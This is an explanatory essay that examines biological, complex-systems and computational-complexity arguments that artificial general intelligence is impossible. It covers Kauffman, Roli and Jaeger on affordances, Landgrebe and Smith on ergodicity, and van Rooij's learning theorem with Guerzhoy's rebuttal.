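Some critics of AGI defend human generality with arguments from biology. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger hold that every organism, even a bacterium, can find new uses for the things around it. They argue that nobody can list those uses in advance, and that an algorithm can deal only with what its description of the world already contains. If they are right, people differ from computers in a way that all living things differ from machines.

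### New uses in evolution

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea of affordances in the 1960s. An affordance depends on the animal as well as the object, so a gap under a door is a way in for a mouse but not for a cat. *The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) defines an affordance as the use of X to accomplish Y, where Y can be an action or a biological function.

Many examples used to support this view come from evolution. Fish probably acquired the swim bladder when water got into an ancestor's lung, and a sac holding both air and water turned out to be useful for controlling buoyancy. Feathers kept animals warm before any animal flew with them. From changes like these, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) conclude in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that nobody can write equations of motion for evolution and that no law entails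 its course. A physicist who predicts the paths of billiard balls starts with all their possible positions and speeds, which the edges of the table limit in advance. A biologist has no such starting point, because the features that matter to survival, such as buoyancy control, arise along the way.

### From screwdrivers to the limits of algorithms

That conclusion is about predicting evolution. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) turned the idea into an argument against AGI. They use the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat's definition of general intelligence. It includes reasoning and learning, which programs do well, but also setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and creating new representations of what one knows.

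They think the last three abilities depend on finding new affordances. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a wax-soaked rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape. Nobody made these objects for that purpose, and the person may have had no plan at the start. They also describe a number puzzle that looks like algebra but becomes easy once the solver treats the digits as shapes and counts their closed loops, two in an 8 and one in a 6.

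Kauffman and Roli next call the number of uses an object has indefinite, meaning that it may be finite but nobody can state it or list the uses. A screwdriver turns screws, but it also opens paint tins, wedges doors and scrapes putty off windows. In their example, its owner could also tie it to a stick, spear fish with it, and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. A screwdriver can short an electrical connection too, which was not a possible use in 1265, and nobody knows what uses people will find for it over the next thousand years. An object's uses depend on the user's goals and abilities and on what else is available, all of which keep changing.

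They then argue that nobody can deduce one use of an object from another. An engine block can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinder bores, weigh down paper or crack coconuts with its corners. A person who uses it as a paperweight needs to know only that it is heavy and can ignore the corners that matter for coconuts. Each use therefore involves a different abstraction from the same object, and one abstraction may leave out a detail that another requires. This supports the second premise of the argument against AGI and makes it more demanding. An agent that coped with open-ended problems would need to keep making new abstractions, since any fixed one would miss some uses.

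In the last step, Roli and colleagues turn to programs. They use the word "ontology" for the objects, properties, relations and operations that a program can represent. Their example is a planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a given goal. It could work out how to open a coconut with an engine block if its ontology specified that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against them breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. Without this information, it could not discover this use.

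Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to LEGO bricks, which fit together only in certain ways. A few kinds of brick allow a huge number of constructions, or an unbounded number if more bricks keep arriving, but every construction combines known parts. A child who also has sticky tape and a cutter can join bricks at any angle and cut them into any shape, so nobody can list the parts and rules beforehand. They think people live in a world like this child's, while programs only recombine known parts. They conclude that "not all organismic behaviors are Turing-computable", which implies the third premise if abstraction is one of the non-computable behaviours. Outside critics reject the inference that what cannot be listed cannot be computed.

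The planning example also raises a difficulty for the claim about deduction. None of the three items mentions using an engine block to open coconuts, but the use follows from their descriptions of the block and the nut in general physical terms, such as shape and material. It would not follow from "This is a good paperweight." Whether someone can deduce a new use therefore depends on the vocabulary they start with. Roli and colleagues need the stronger claim that no general vocabulary would be enough to deduce all the uses that people can find.

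Kauffman and Roli discuss a similar objection, that evolution might be predictable from a sufficiently basic description of the universe. They answer that physicists explain large things by their parts, but biologists often explain parts by the whole they belong to. Hearts exist because pumping blood kept whole animals alive. A biologist can explain this after hearts have appeared, but could not have predicted it. This is a reasonable point about explanation, but it doesn't show that a physical description would leave out anything needed to find out whether a coconut will break.

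### Whether the uses of an object form a set

Kauffman and Roli also make the more radical claim that set theory cannot be applied to affordances as they emerge over time. Under the axiom of extensionality, two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Nobody can establish all the uses of a screwdriver once and for all, so nobody can prove that a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses. Kauffman and Roli infer that the axiom fails.

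They also argue that numbers cannot be applied to uses either. One standard construction of the whole numbers, Peano's, starts from zero and a relation that takes each number to the next. They say that no object has exactly zero uses and that uses have no natural order, so nothing corresponds to zero or to "the next one". They conclude that no equations or probabilities apply to new affordances. In the first preprint of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, they claimed that affordances elude formalization "in mathematical terms", and the published version narrows this to set theory. A referee pointed out, in the reports published with the paper, that the argument does not exclude mathematics built on other foundations. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) repeats the claim and adds that essentially all of mathematics rests on set theory.

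The axiom of extensionality does not require anyone to know a set's members. For example, nobody knows whether any even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, but mathematicians still treat such numbers, if any, as a set. Kauffman and Roli could reply that these numbers either exist already or never will, whereas the future uses of a screwdriver do not exist yet. Their claim would then depend on the view that the future is open, which has little bearing on problem solving. A person with a leaking ceiling needs a use that is available tonight. Kauffman and Roli accept that scientists can model the organisms that exist at a given moment, and their argument does not rule out a program that searches the uses that exist at that moment.

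They also leave unclear what kind of impossibility they mean. When a referee asked whether the obstacle lay in human knowledge or in reality, they said reality. But when they discuss the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's imaginary being, which knows every force and position in nature and can calculate the whole future, their first response is that they mean "human impossibility". If people cannot foresee new uses, that is a limit on people and no reason to think they can do something computers can't.

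### Why inference adds no new categories

Roli and colleagues argue that a program cannot escape its ontology by reasoning from what it observes, because none of the three kinds of reasoning that philosophers usually distinguish can add a category. Induction generalizes from cases. Someone who sees many black ravens may conclude that all ravens are black, but they must already have the categories "raven" and "black". Deduction only draws out what the premises contain. Abduction infers the most likely explanation of an observation. If a car won't start, the battery may be dead, but only someone who has already divided the car into working parts can think of this. Someone who saw the car as a device for frying eggs on a hot engine would divide it differently.

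They make the same objection to Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to each hypothesis and revise it as evidence comes in. A program that kept improving its estimates of how well engine blocks hold down paper would never reach the hypothesis about coconuts, because it didn't start with that hypothesis.

Roli and colleagues propose instead that organisms find new features of the world by making meaning, a process they call semiosis. They cite New Caledonian crows, which use tools to solve problems that take several steps, and the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch and then moving on to the next dark room. They take each switch to be an insight that is neither deduction nor induction. But neither example shows that the process is not a computation. Wiles was describing how discovery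 feels, which is poor evidence about the process that produces it, and the crows show that animals improvise, which nobody in this dispute denies.

### Self-maintenance as the source of goals

Roli and colleagues think that programs are confined to their ontologies because programs do not want anything. Their account of wanting begins with the living cell. Enzymes speed up the cell's chemical reactions without being used up, and the reactions produce the materials for more enzymes. The membrane keeps conditions inside the cell suitable for the reactions, which in turn maintain the membrane. Biologists call this arrangement organizational closure, meaning that each structure that controls the cell's processes depends on other such structures and helps to produce others. A candle flame also keeps its shape while matter and energy pass through it, but it does not make its own parts.

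A cell dies if it stops maintaining itself, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep going. Some things are therefore good for the cell and others bad. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison without being aware that it does so. In this theory, something is relevant to an organism if it helps or hinders the organism's goals, so nothing is relevant to a system without goals of its own. Jaeger (2023) applies this to language models in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that their designers set their goals, even one as broad as finding patterns in a huge collection of text to continue a phrase.

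Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production. John von Neumann designed a pattern on a grid of simple cells that builds copies of itself, and later researchers wrote programs that can change their own rules. Jaeger still doubts that such a program would be alive, because computer engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, while in a living cell the two are inseparable. The genome encodes the enzymes that read it, and those enzymes work only after folding into shape in a fluid that the whole cell regulates. He predicts that AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory.

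This theory explains the goal of survival better than it explains the range of human goals. For example, it doesn't clearly explain why someone would set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. In a footnote to *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that nobody yet fully understands how this basic standard of good and bad relates to other standards.

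The contrast with machines also needs more support. Natural selection gave the bacterium its taste for sugar, much as a programmer gives a program its objective. Jaeger answers that the bacterium's goal serves the bacterium, while the program's goal serves somebody else. That difference is real, but it concerns who benefits when a problem is solved. It would take a further argument to show that it affects which problems a system can solve.

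### Small worlds and large worlds

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage distinguished small worlds, in which someone has specified all the possibilities, from large worlds, in which nobody has. Roulette is a small world and choosing a career is a large one. Jaeger and colleagues, who include the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the philosopher Denis Walsh, argue that organisms live in large worlds, while algorithms operate in small ones. An organism has to pick out what matters before it has a defined problem to solve, and they call this relevance realization. What matters depends on the organism. The thickness of water matters to a paramecium, a single cell that has to drill through it as if through syrup. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness but needs a shape that lets water flow past smoothly.

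Jaeger and colleagues direct this argument against Simon and Newell's theory of problem solving. Before applying a heuristic, the solver must recognize that the situation suits it. That requires knowing which features matter, so the heuristic presupposes a solution to the problem of relevance. Simon's answer to a similar complaint was a second process that detects cues and changes the problem space. Jaeger and colleagues would regard that process as part of a larger predefined frame, because they say the same of any algorithm that uses rules to choose among frames.

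They also argue that no algorithm could identify what is relevant. Nobody can list the features that might matter, for the same reason that nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver. Relevant features share no property that a programmer could use to define them, and knowing that one feature is relevant does not generally tell us whether another is.

In their theory, an organism's goals, actions and affordances also depend on one another. Suppose a bacterium encounters sugar and poison in the same place. The sugar is an opportunity only because the bacterium needs food and can swim, and the poison is a threat only because the bacterium can die. If it swims towards the sugar, its surroundings change, which changes the actions available to it and perhaps the order of its priorities. None of the three comes first, so nobody can specify one and calculate the others from it. Jaeger and colleagues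 find the same mutual dependence in the parts of a cell, none of which could exist or work without the others.

From here, they reach the conclusion that relevance realization is not computable in four steps:

1. An algorithm can start only when something has already specified the possible states, the goal and the available operations.
2. Relevance realization is the process that provides this specification.
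3. If relevance realization were itself an algorithm, it would need a specification of its own, which would lead to a circle or an infinite regress.
4. Organisms do realize relevance, so they must do it by some process that is not an algorithm.

Jaeger and colleagues compare this to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, with axioms that a program could list, leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. They argue that a program could similarly imitate many aspects of relevance realization but never all of it. However, they do not construct a behaviour that a given program would miss, whereas Gödel constructed an unprovable truth for each such system.

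The regress in the third step shows that an agent can't choose every frame by searching within an earlier one. It does not show that the first frame must come from something other than computation, because an agent might start with a frame it never chose and revise it as things happen. Bacteria seem to do this on Jaeger and colleagues' account, which describes bacterial responses as habits that evolved through trial and error over countless generations. Jaeger and colleagues would object that a program that revises its frame is only following a larger frame that its programmer supplied. They would then need to show that an organism's inherited habits and its ways of changing them do not also amount to a larger frame.

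Jaeger and colleagues also qualify what they mean by "not computable". The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had claimed that no program could fully capture the circular organization of a cell, but other researchers later simulated his model of it. Jaeger and colleagues accept this result in a footnote and say that Rosen missed the point, because "computability is not the issue, but formalizability is". They argue that a simulated loop needs only a programmer to start it, while a real cell cannot start working until all its parts are present. But the third premise is about computability, and a computer might still be able to do everything organisms do even if they cannot be described completely.

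### The frame problem

Jaeger and colleagues regard relevance as the most general form of the frame problem, which AI researchers have discussed since 1969. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic that year, and found that they had to state what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Painting a box, for example, changes its colour but not its position. With 50 actions and 100 properties, a programmer might have to write nearly 5,000 statements that an action does not affect a property. Logicians later found compact ways to express this information, but there remained the more general problem of how an agent can find the few beliefs that an event affects without checking all the others.

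Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticizing AI in the 1960s, argued that people do not usually have to solve this problem. A person is always already in some situation, with a body, needs and skills that make certain things stand out. A program that works from facts needs rules about which facts matter, then rules about when to apply those rules, and so on. Jaeger and colleagues describe a very similar regress and add a biological explanation of where needs come from. Dreyfus mainly criticized programs that used explicit facts and rules. He thought neural networks, which learn from examples, were more promising, but expected them to generalize as people do only if they shared human needs and had a similar body.

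The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related problem, though he was a leading defender of the view that much of the mind is a computer. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that any belief might bear on any other, so a fact about plants could in principle matter to astronomy. Good reasoning also depends on features of the whole body of beliefs, such as its simplicity, and a change that simplifies one theory may complicate another. But each step of a computation responds only to the few symbols it is working on. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor concluded that this kind of computation cannot explain reasoning that draws on the whole body of beliefs.

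Fodor worried largely about computing time. A program could examine all its beliefs every time it drew a conclusion, but that would take far too long. His argument therefore suggests that global inference is intractable rather than uncomputable. Roli and colleagues make the stronger claim that even unlimited time would not help a program whose ontology lacks the category it needs.

### Robots, learning machines and mimics

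Roli and colleagues apply this objection to robots too, even though a robot can learn from the physical world through its sensors. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. Throwing the nuts at a wall does not work. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. It might also push the block to the left or tip it over. It cannot tell which of these discoveries will be useful, and it may need to combine several before a nut opens. Until then, it has no sign that it is getting closer. Roli and colleagues conclude that the robot would depend on "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

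Finding a new use by blind luck is slow but possible. Roli and colleagues also think that a useful action can spread through variation and selection, and evolution had no foresight when it turned a lung into a swim bladder. Their example gives a good reason to expect robots to improvise poorly, but it does not show that no robot could improvise. They separately object that somebody else gave the robot its goal.

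Another possible counterexample is deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers find patterns that nobody described to them. Roli and colleagues reply that the design of the network, the variables in the data and the measure of success already implicitly determine what the program can find. Similarly, they argue that when a chess program surprises its users, every move still follows from the program, even if no person could have predicted it.

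This reply makes their position very hard to test. If everything that follows from a program and its data was already implicit in them, nothing a computer produces could count as new, however useful or unexpected, and the claim that computers only recombine would be true by definition. Roli and colleagues would need an independent test of novelty that a human invention passes and a machine's fails.

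Their main empirical evidence comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers simulate evolution on computers. In a simulation called Avida, programs compete for resources and reproduce with random changes, and some have evolved into predators or parasites. Roli and colleagues say that such simulations always eventually stop becoming more complex, and that this happens because the designers decided at the start what could count as food. The pattern fits their theory, but it could also arise because the simulated worlds were too small and simple to reward further complexity.

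Roli and colleagues say they rule out AGI only in the "current algorithmic frame" of research, and they leave open that engineers might build intelligent robots out of living cells. But they define that frame as everything a Turing machine can do, so it covers future software as well as today's.

The last objection, which Roli and colleagues describe as quite serious, is that an advanced program might imitate an organism so well that no experiment could tell the two apart. They admit that people easily see purpose where there is none. In a San Francisco science museum, visitors tried to touch a dot of red light that moved away whenever they came close. It seemed to be escaping on purpose, but a simple feedback mechanism controlled it. Roli and colleagues answer that their theory also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, and that it lets them take agency seriously instead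 of explaining it away.

That may be a good reason to believe that organisms are agents and the imitation is not. But most people define AGI by what a system can do. A program that opened the coconut, stopped the leak and handled every other problem as well as a person would count as generally intelligent, whether or not it wanted anything.

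## The view that a program for general intelligence could not be obtained

Roli and colleagues claim that no algorithm could do everything organisms do. Other critics of AGI allow that a program with human-level intelligence may exist, but deny that anyone could obtain it. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue for this from the mathematics of complex systems, while van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue for it from a theorem about how much computation learning requires. Neither argument therefore supports the premise that no computable method achieves abstraction, but if nobody could ever build AGI, the existence of a suitable program would make little practical difference.

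### Why a model of the brain might be out of reach

Landgrebe and Smith define AGI as AI that at least equals human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. In outline, their argument has four premises:

1. The only way to engineer AGI is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
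3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

They conclude that AGI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine and that no machine will match even a crow's general cognitive abilities.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations. In a complex system, the parts affect one another, energy keeps flowing in and out, and the same part behaves differently in different contexts. A complex system also has no fixed list of quantities that describe its state, and Kauffman and his co-authors say the same about evolution.

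Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they explain that they do not consider a complex system's behaviour uncomputable once someone knows its equations and starting conditions. They think nobody can find these out, which is also part of their answer to people who say that a computer can simulate any physical system. They accept that partial models are possible, and count a language model's mostly correct syntax as one.

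### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

Landgrebe and Smith put the formal part of their case in terms of ergodicity. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin once, about half the tosses will be heads, and the same is true if one person tosses a fair coin a thousand times. Coin tossing is ergodic, which means that the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories.

Now suppose each person draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, then tosses that coin repeatedly. About half the people will still get heads on any given toss, but each person will see only heads or only tails. This process is non-ergodic because no one person's tosses have the same proportion of heads as the average across people.

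The exact definition starts with a set of possible states, a probability for each collection of states, and a rule T that takes each state to the next without changing those probabilities. A collection is invariant if the system can never enter or leave it. The system is ergodic if every invariant collection has a probability of 0 or 1. In the example with the bag, the histories that contain only heads form an invariant collection with a probability of 1/2, so the process is not ergodic. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system, the average of any well-behaved quantity f over the successive states x, T(x), T(T(x)) and so on approaches the expected value of f for almost every starting state x.

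Landgrebe and Smith borrow a second example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But over a long series, a player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The factor per round is then the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

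Suppose everyone starts with £100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, although three players out of four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the average is about £13,150, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 pence. About six players in seven have less than they started with, and a few very lucky players keep the average high.

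The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it is a simple case and say that real complex systems lack its regularity. If they are right, the difficulty comes from the lack of regular patterns, not from non-ergodicity. An ergodic process can also be unpredictable, as with tosses of a fair coin, where nobody can predict the next result.

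### Training data and a changing world

The connection with AI comes from the theory of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Its empirical risk is its average error on those examples, and its true risk is its expected error on new cases. If the training examples and the new cases are random samples from the same probability distribution, theorems guarantee that the two risks will probably be close, provided there are enough examples for the type of program being trained. This guarantee does not hold if the new cases come from a different distribution.

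A program might learn from a year of records to estimate journey times across a city. If a bridge then closes, the program's small errors during training no longer indicate how accurate it will be. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life always poses this problem because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. In their view, the world will keep producing cases that the training data did not cover, so no sample of human behaviour can be adequate.

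The example of the bag shows a gap in this reasoning. A program trained on the whole crowd would predict that each person gets heads half the time, and would be badly wrong about every individual. But a program that used each person's first toss to predict the rest would never be wrong, even though the process is still non-ergodic. Learning becomes much harder when the rules change, for instance if somebody secretly swaps the coins.

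A program that loses its guarantee of success may still succeed. If a bridge closed, a program that had memorized typical travel times for each route would do badly. One that had learned how traffic spreads through a road network could remove the bridge from its map and calculate new times. The second program would do better because its model is more abstract and so fits many road networks, including some it was not trained on. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that human affairs contain no structure that would help a program in this way, and the statistical theory does not address that question.

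### What universal approximation proves

Defenders of neural networks sometimes answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorems. A network consists of units that each multiply their inputs by adjustable weights, add the results and apply a fixed function to the total. In 1989, George Cybenko, and Kurt Hornik with two colleagues, proved that a network with a single hidden layer of such units can approximate any continuous function over a closed and bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, if it has enough units. The defenders conclude that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can produce it.

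A simple example shows what the theorem does and does not guarantee. A network of ten units, each of which outputs zero up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line, can approximate y = x² between 0 and 1 with ten straight segments. Its error in that range never exceeds 0.0025. Beyond 1, the last segment continues in a straight line, so for an input of 10 the network outputs 18.1 instead of 100.

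Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite amount of data will find them. They add that it covers a fixed range of inputs, while the range of situations in life keeps shifting. It also assumes a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that there is one for human behaviour.

The first two points are right, and they are enough to show that the theorem does not prove that anyone can build AGI. The third is weaker. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, but this shows only that the answer depends on more than the question. A function that also took the person's whole history as input could give both answers. Such a function might be so hard to learn that no one could find it, but that is no reason to doubt that it exists.

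### Whether the model has to be perfect

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility. He distinguishes the "Epistemic Cannot", the claim that no mathematical method known today can model complex systems, from the stronger "Logical Cannot", the claim that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith explicitly make the stronger claim and compare it with the unsolvability of the halting problem, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book.

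Landgrebe and Smith instead offer a judgement about the future of mathematics. They say that a suitable method would have to be a greater discovery than calculus, and that eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also points out that Stefan Thurner and his co-authors, the experts on complex systems whom Landgrebe and Smith cite, describe such systems as algorithmic and reject the idea that nobody can understand them.

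Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call the models unobtainable "in-practice", which sounds closer to the weaker claim, but they still maintain that no machine will ever achieve AGI. A claim about all future practice is hard to justify by listing methods that fail at present.

Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs an accurate model of the brain. He distinguishes emulating a system (going through the same steps) from simulating it (producing the same outputs by any means). He quotes computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still do not understand feathers. Landgrebe and Smith write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that takes over complex human tasks, and they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that human drivers are nowhere near that reliable.

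Rapaport also argues that every model, including the one in a person's head, has to leave things out. A balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas would have far more information than one who read the instruments, and would fly worse. Landgrebe and Smith's own example supports him. They say the molecules in a bottle of water behave ergodically at rest and non-ergodically once someone heats or shakes the bottle. Yet an engineer can calculate how long the bottle will take to warm up without following individual molecules. Rapaport is in effect recommending abstraction, and Landgrebe and Smith's third premise is much less plausible if a model may be abstract.

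Landgrebe and Smith demand accuracy because small errors in a model of a complex system grow exponentially. An error that doubles every second grows from a millionth to a whole unit in twenty seconds. This would make it hopeless to predict exactly what a particular person will say tomorrow, but a machine can be intelligent without predicting any particular person. Weather models fail as forecasts after about two weeks for the same reason, but they still produce realistic storms if they keep running. Similarly, a simulated brain that soon diverged from the original might still behave like some other intelligent person. Rapaport makes the related point that human intelligence covers a range and AGI only has to fall within it.

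### A brain with a finite past

People also have to act using only finite data from the past, which come from their own experience and from what evolution has built into their brains. The statistical guarantee depends on where the data come from, not on who uses them, so brains lack it as well as programs. Since people are intelligent without the guarantee, its absence does not make intelligence impossible.

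Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". They define intelligence as this ability but do not explain how the brain has it. People also don't come to new situations entirely unprepared, since they spend years learning as children. Rapaport asks whether Landgrebe and Smith are crediting people with some mysterious ability that machines cannot have, a description they can't accept as materialists.

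Landgrebe and Smith might say that the brain copes because it is itself a complex system and does not work by constructing mathematical models of its surroundings. This is plausible, but it implies that intelligence does not require a predictive model of the world. A machine might then manage without one too, and their argument would depend entirely on its first premise, that engineers can obtain an intelligent machine only by modelling the brain. Landgrebe and Smith consider other strategies in their book and reject them. Rapaport thinks several remain open, such as combining statistical learning with explicit reasoning about common sense, or raising a machine from childhood among people, as Turing suggested.

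Landgrebe and Smith also argue that much human skill operates below consciousness, so nobody could supply a machine with suitable data about it. This may seriously hinder learning such skills from text, but the argument applies less clearly to a robot, which produces its own data whenever it practises.

### The problem of learning human behaviour

The argument from complex systems relies on how messy the real world is. Van Rooij and colleagues instead imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. Dr Ingenia has data about human behaviour with no errors or bias, and can use any machine learning method that anyone will ever invent. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that she would still fail to obtain such a program.

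They call her task AI-by-Learning. A situation is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is another string of bits. Dr Ingenia can draw as many random pairs of situations and behaviours as she likes from a probability distribution D, which represents what people do. For each situation s, some set of behaviours B<sub>s</sub>, out of the set B of all possible behaviours, counts as human-like. She has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that satisfies

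Pr[A(s) is in B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat that chance. The margin can be tiny, as it only has to be at least 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed number d, once n is large enough. With n = 100 and d = 2, for example, the minimum would be one in ten thousand. Dr Ingenia's method needs only a probability of success, δ(n), that is similarly small but not negligible.

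The limit on length makes this a problem about abstraction. When n is large, a program that fits into K bits cannot store a separate response to each situation, so it has to treat many of them alike.

### What "intractable" means in the theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues state in their Ingenia theorem that AI-by-Learning is intractable, by which they mean NP-hard. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which someone can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for all of them.

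Most experts believe that no such method exists, which they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, the time needed to solve an NP-hard problem eventually outgrows every fixed power of the problem's size. When n is 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second completes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but would take about 40 trillion years to complete 2<sup>n</sup> steps.

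The theorem is about how much computation it takes to find the program. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that every candidate program might itself run quickly.

Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with human behaviour. The solver can draw random samples from some distribution, each consisting of an n-bit input and a yes/no label. The solver is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts the label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

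Ciphers help explain why two such different cases can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a cipher with a secret 128-bit key generates the labels. A short program that contains the key predicts every label, but the labels look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, and there are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> keys to try.

Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

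1. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to the method, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as human behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

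If no program of the permitted length beats chance noticeably, the procedure finds nothing and answers correctly. If a perfect program exists, each run has a reasonable probability of finding one that beats chance. If that probability is one in a hundred, for instance, a thousand runs would all fail only about once in 23,000 attempts. The procedure would therefore solve a problem that Hirahara showed to be intractable, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist. Because the procedure makes random choices and may occasionally be wrong, this conclusion requires a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that even fast randomized methods cannot solve every problem in NP.

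From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human until someone tests it rigorously. They apply this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind. They also do not think engineers could model the mind piece by piece, because a quick way to make and join the pieces would be a quick way to solve the whole problem.

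### Whether the theorem is about people

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto accepts that learning can be intractable but denies that the theorem concerns human behaviour. Guerzhoy points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, and the learning method has to work for all of them. Under the theorem, a method that learned human behaviour very well but was useless against ciphers would count as a failure.

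Guerzhoy reads the proof as showing that no fast method can learn everything for which a fast program exists, which computer scientists have known in general terms since the 1980s. He replaces "human behaviour" in the argument with the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. With no other changes, the proof would show that no program could learn to classify those photographs, but programs have done so successfully since 2012. It would also show that no program could learn the trivial task of telling light images from dark ones.

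Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one that people might make about the satisfiability problem, in which the task is to assign true or false to each of several statements so that a given formula is true. The problem is NP-hard, but many formulas are easy to solve, including all those built from clauses with only two parts each. The hardness of the general problem therefore doesn't show that a particular formula is hard. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues need to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

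Learning human-like behaviour seems unlikely to be hard by the standard van Rooij and colleagues use. Suppose the situations are typed questions and the behaviours are strings of a hundred characters. Almost every such string is gibberish, so a random string has practically no chance of being a suitable answer. A program that always typed "I don't know" would easily beat chance without any training. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even this low standard, which is hard to believe if ordinary conversation is the test. They set the standard low to make the theorem stronger. A realistic test of human-likeness would be far more demanding, but they would then need a proof that human behaviour is hard to learn by that test.

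Such a proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and Guerzhoy points out that nobody has one. Van Rooij and colleagues restrict D to distributions that a computer can sample from quickly, which fits their assumption that thinking is computation. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is much too loose, since it admits sources that produce mostly gibberish. Human behaviour has far more structure. For example, a record of people playing chess has to reflect the rules of chess.

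A defender of the theorem might say that human behaviour includes hard cases, because a person with pen and paper can follow any algorithm, including a cipher. Guerzhoy considers the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. No program could learn to predict the encrypted messages without the key, but no human observer could either, so this failure would not make a program less intelligent than people. Both people and computers can encrypt a message if they have the key and the instructions.

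### Learners that start with the right assumptions

Guerzhoy's remaining objection is that a learner may solve a particular problem quickly if its assumptions, or inductive bias, suit that problem. Convolutional networks, for example, which look for the same local patterns everywhere in an image, learn to recognize photographs much more easily than networks without that assumption. Guerzhoy concedes that researchers may never discover suitable assumptions for AGI, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

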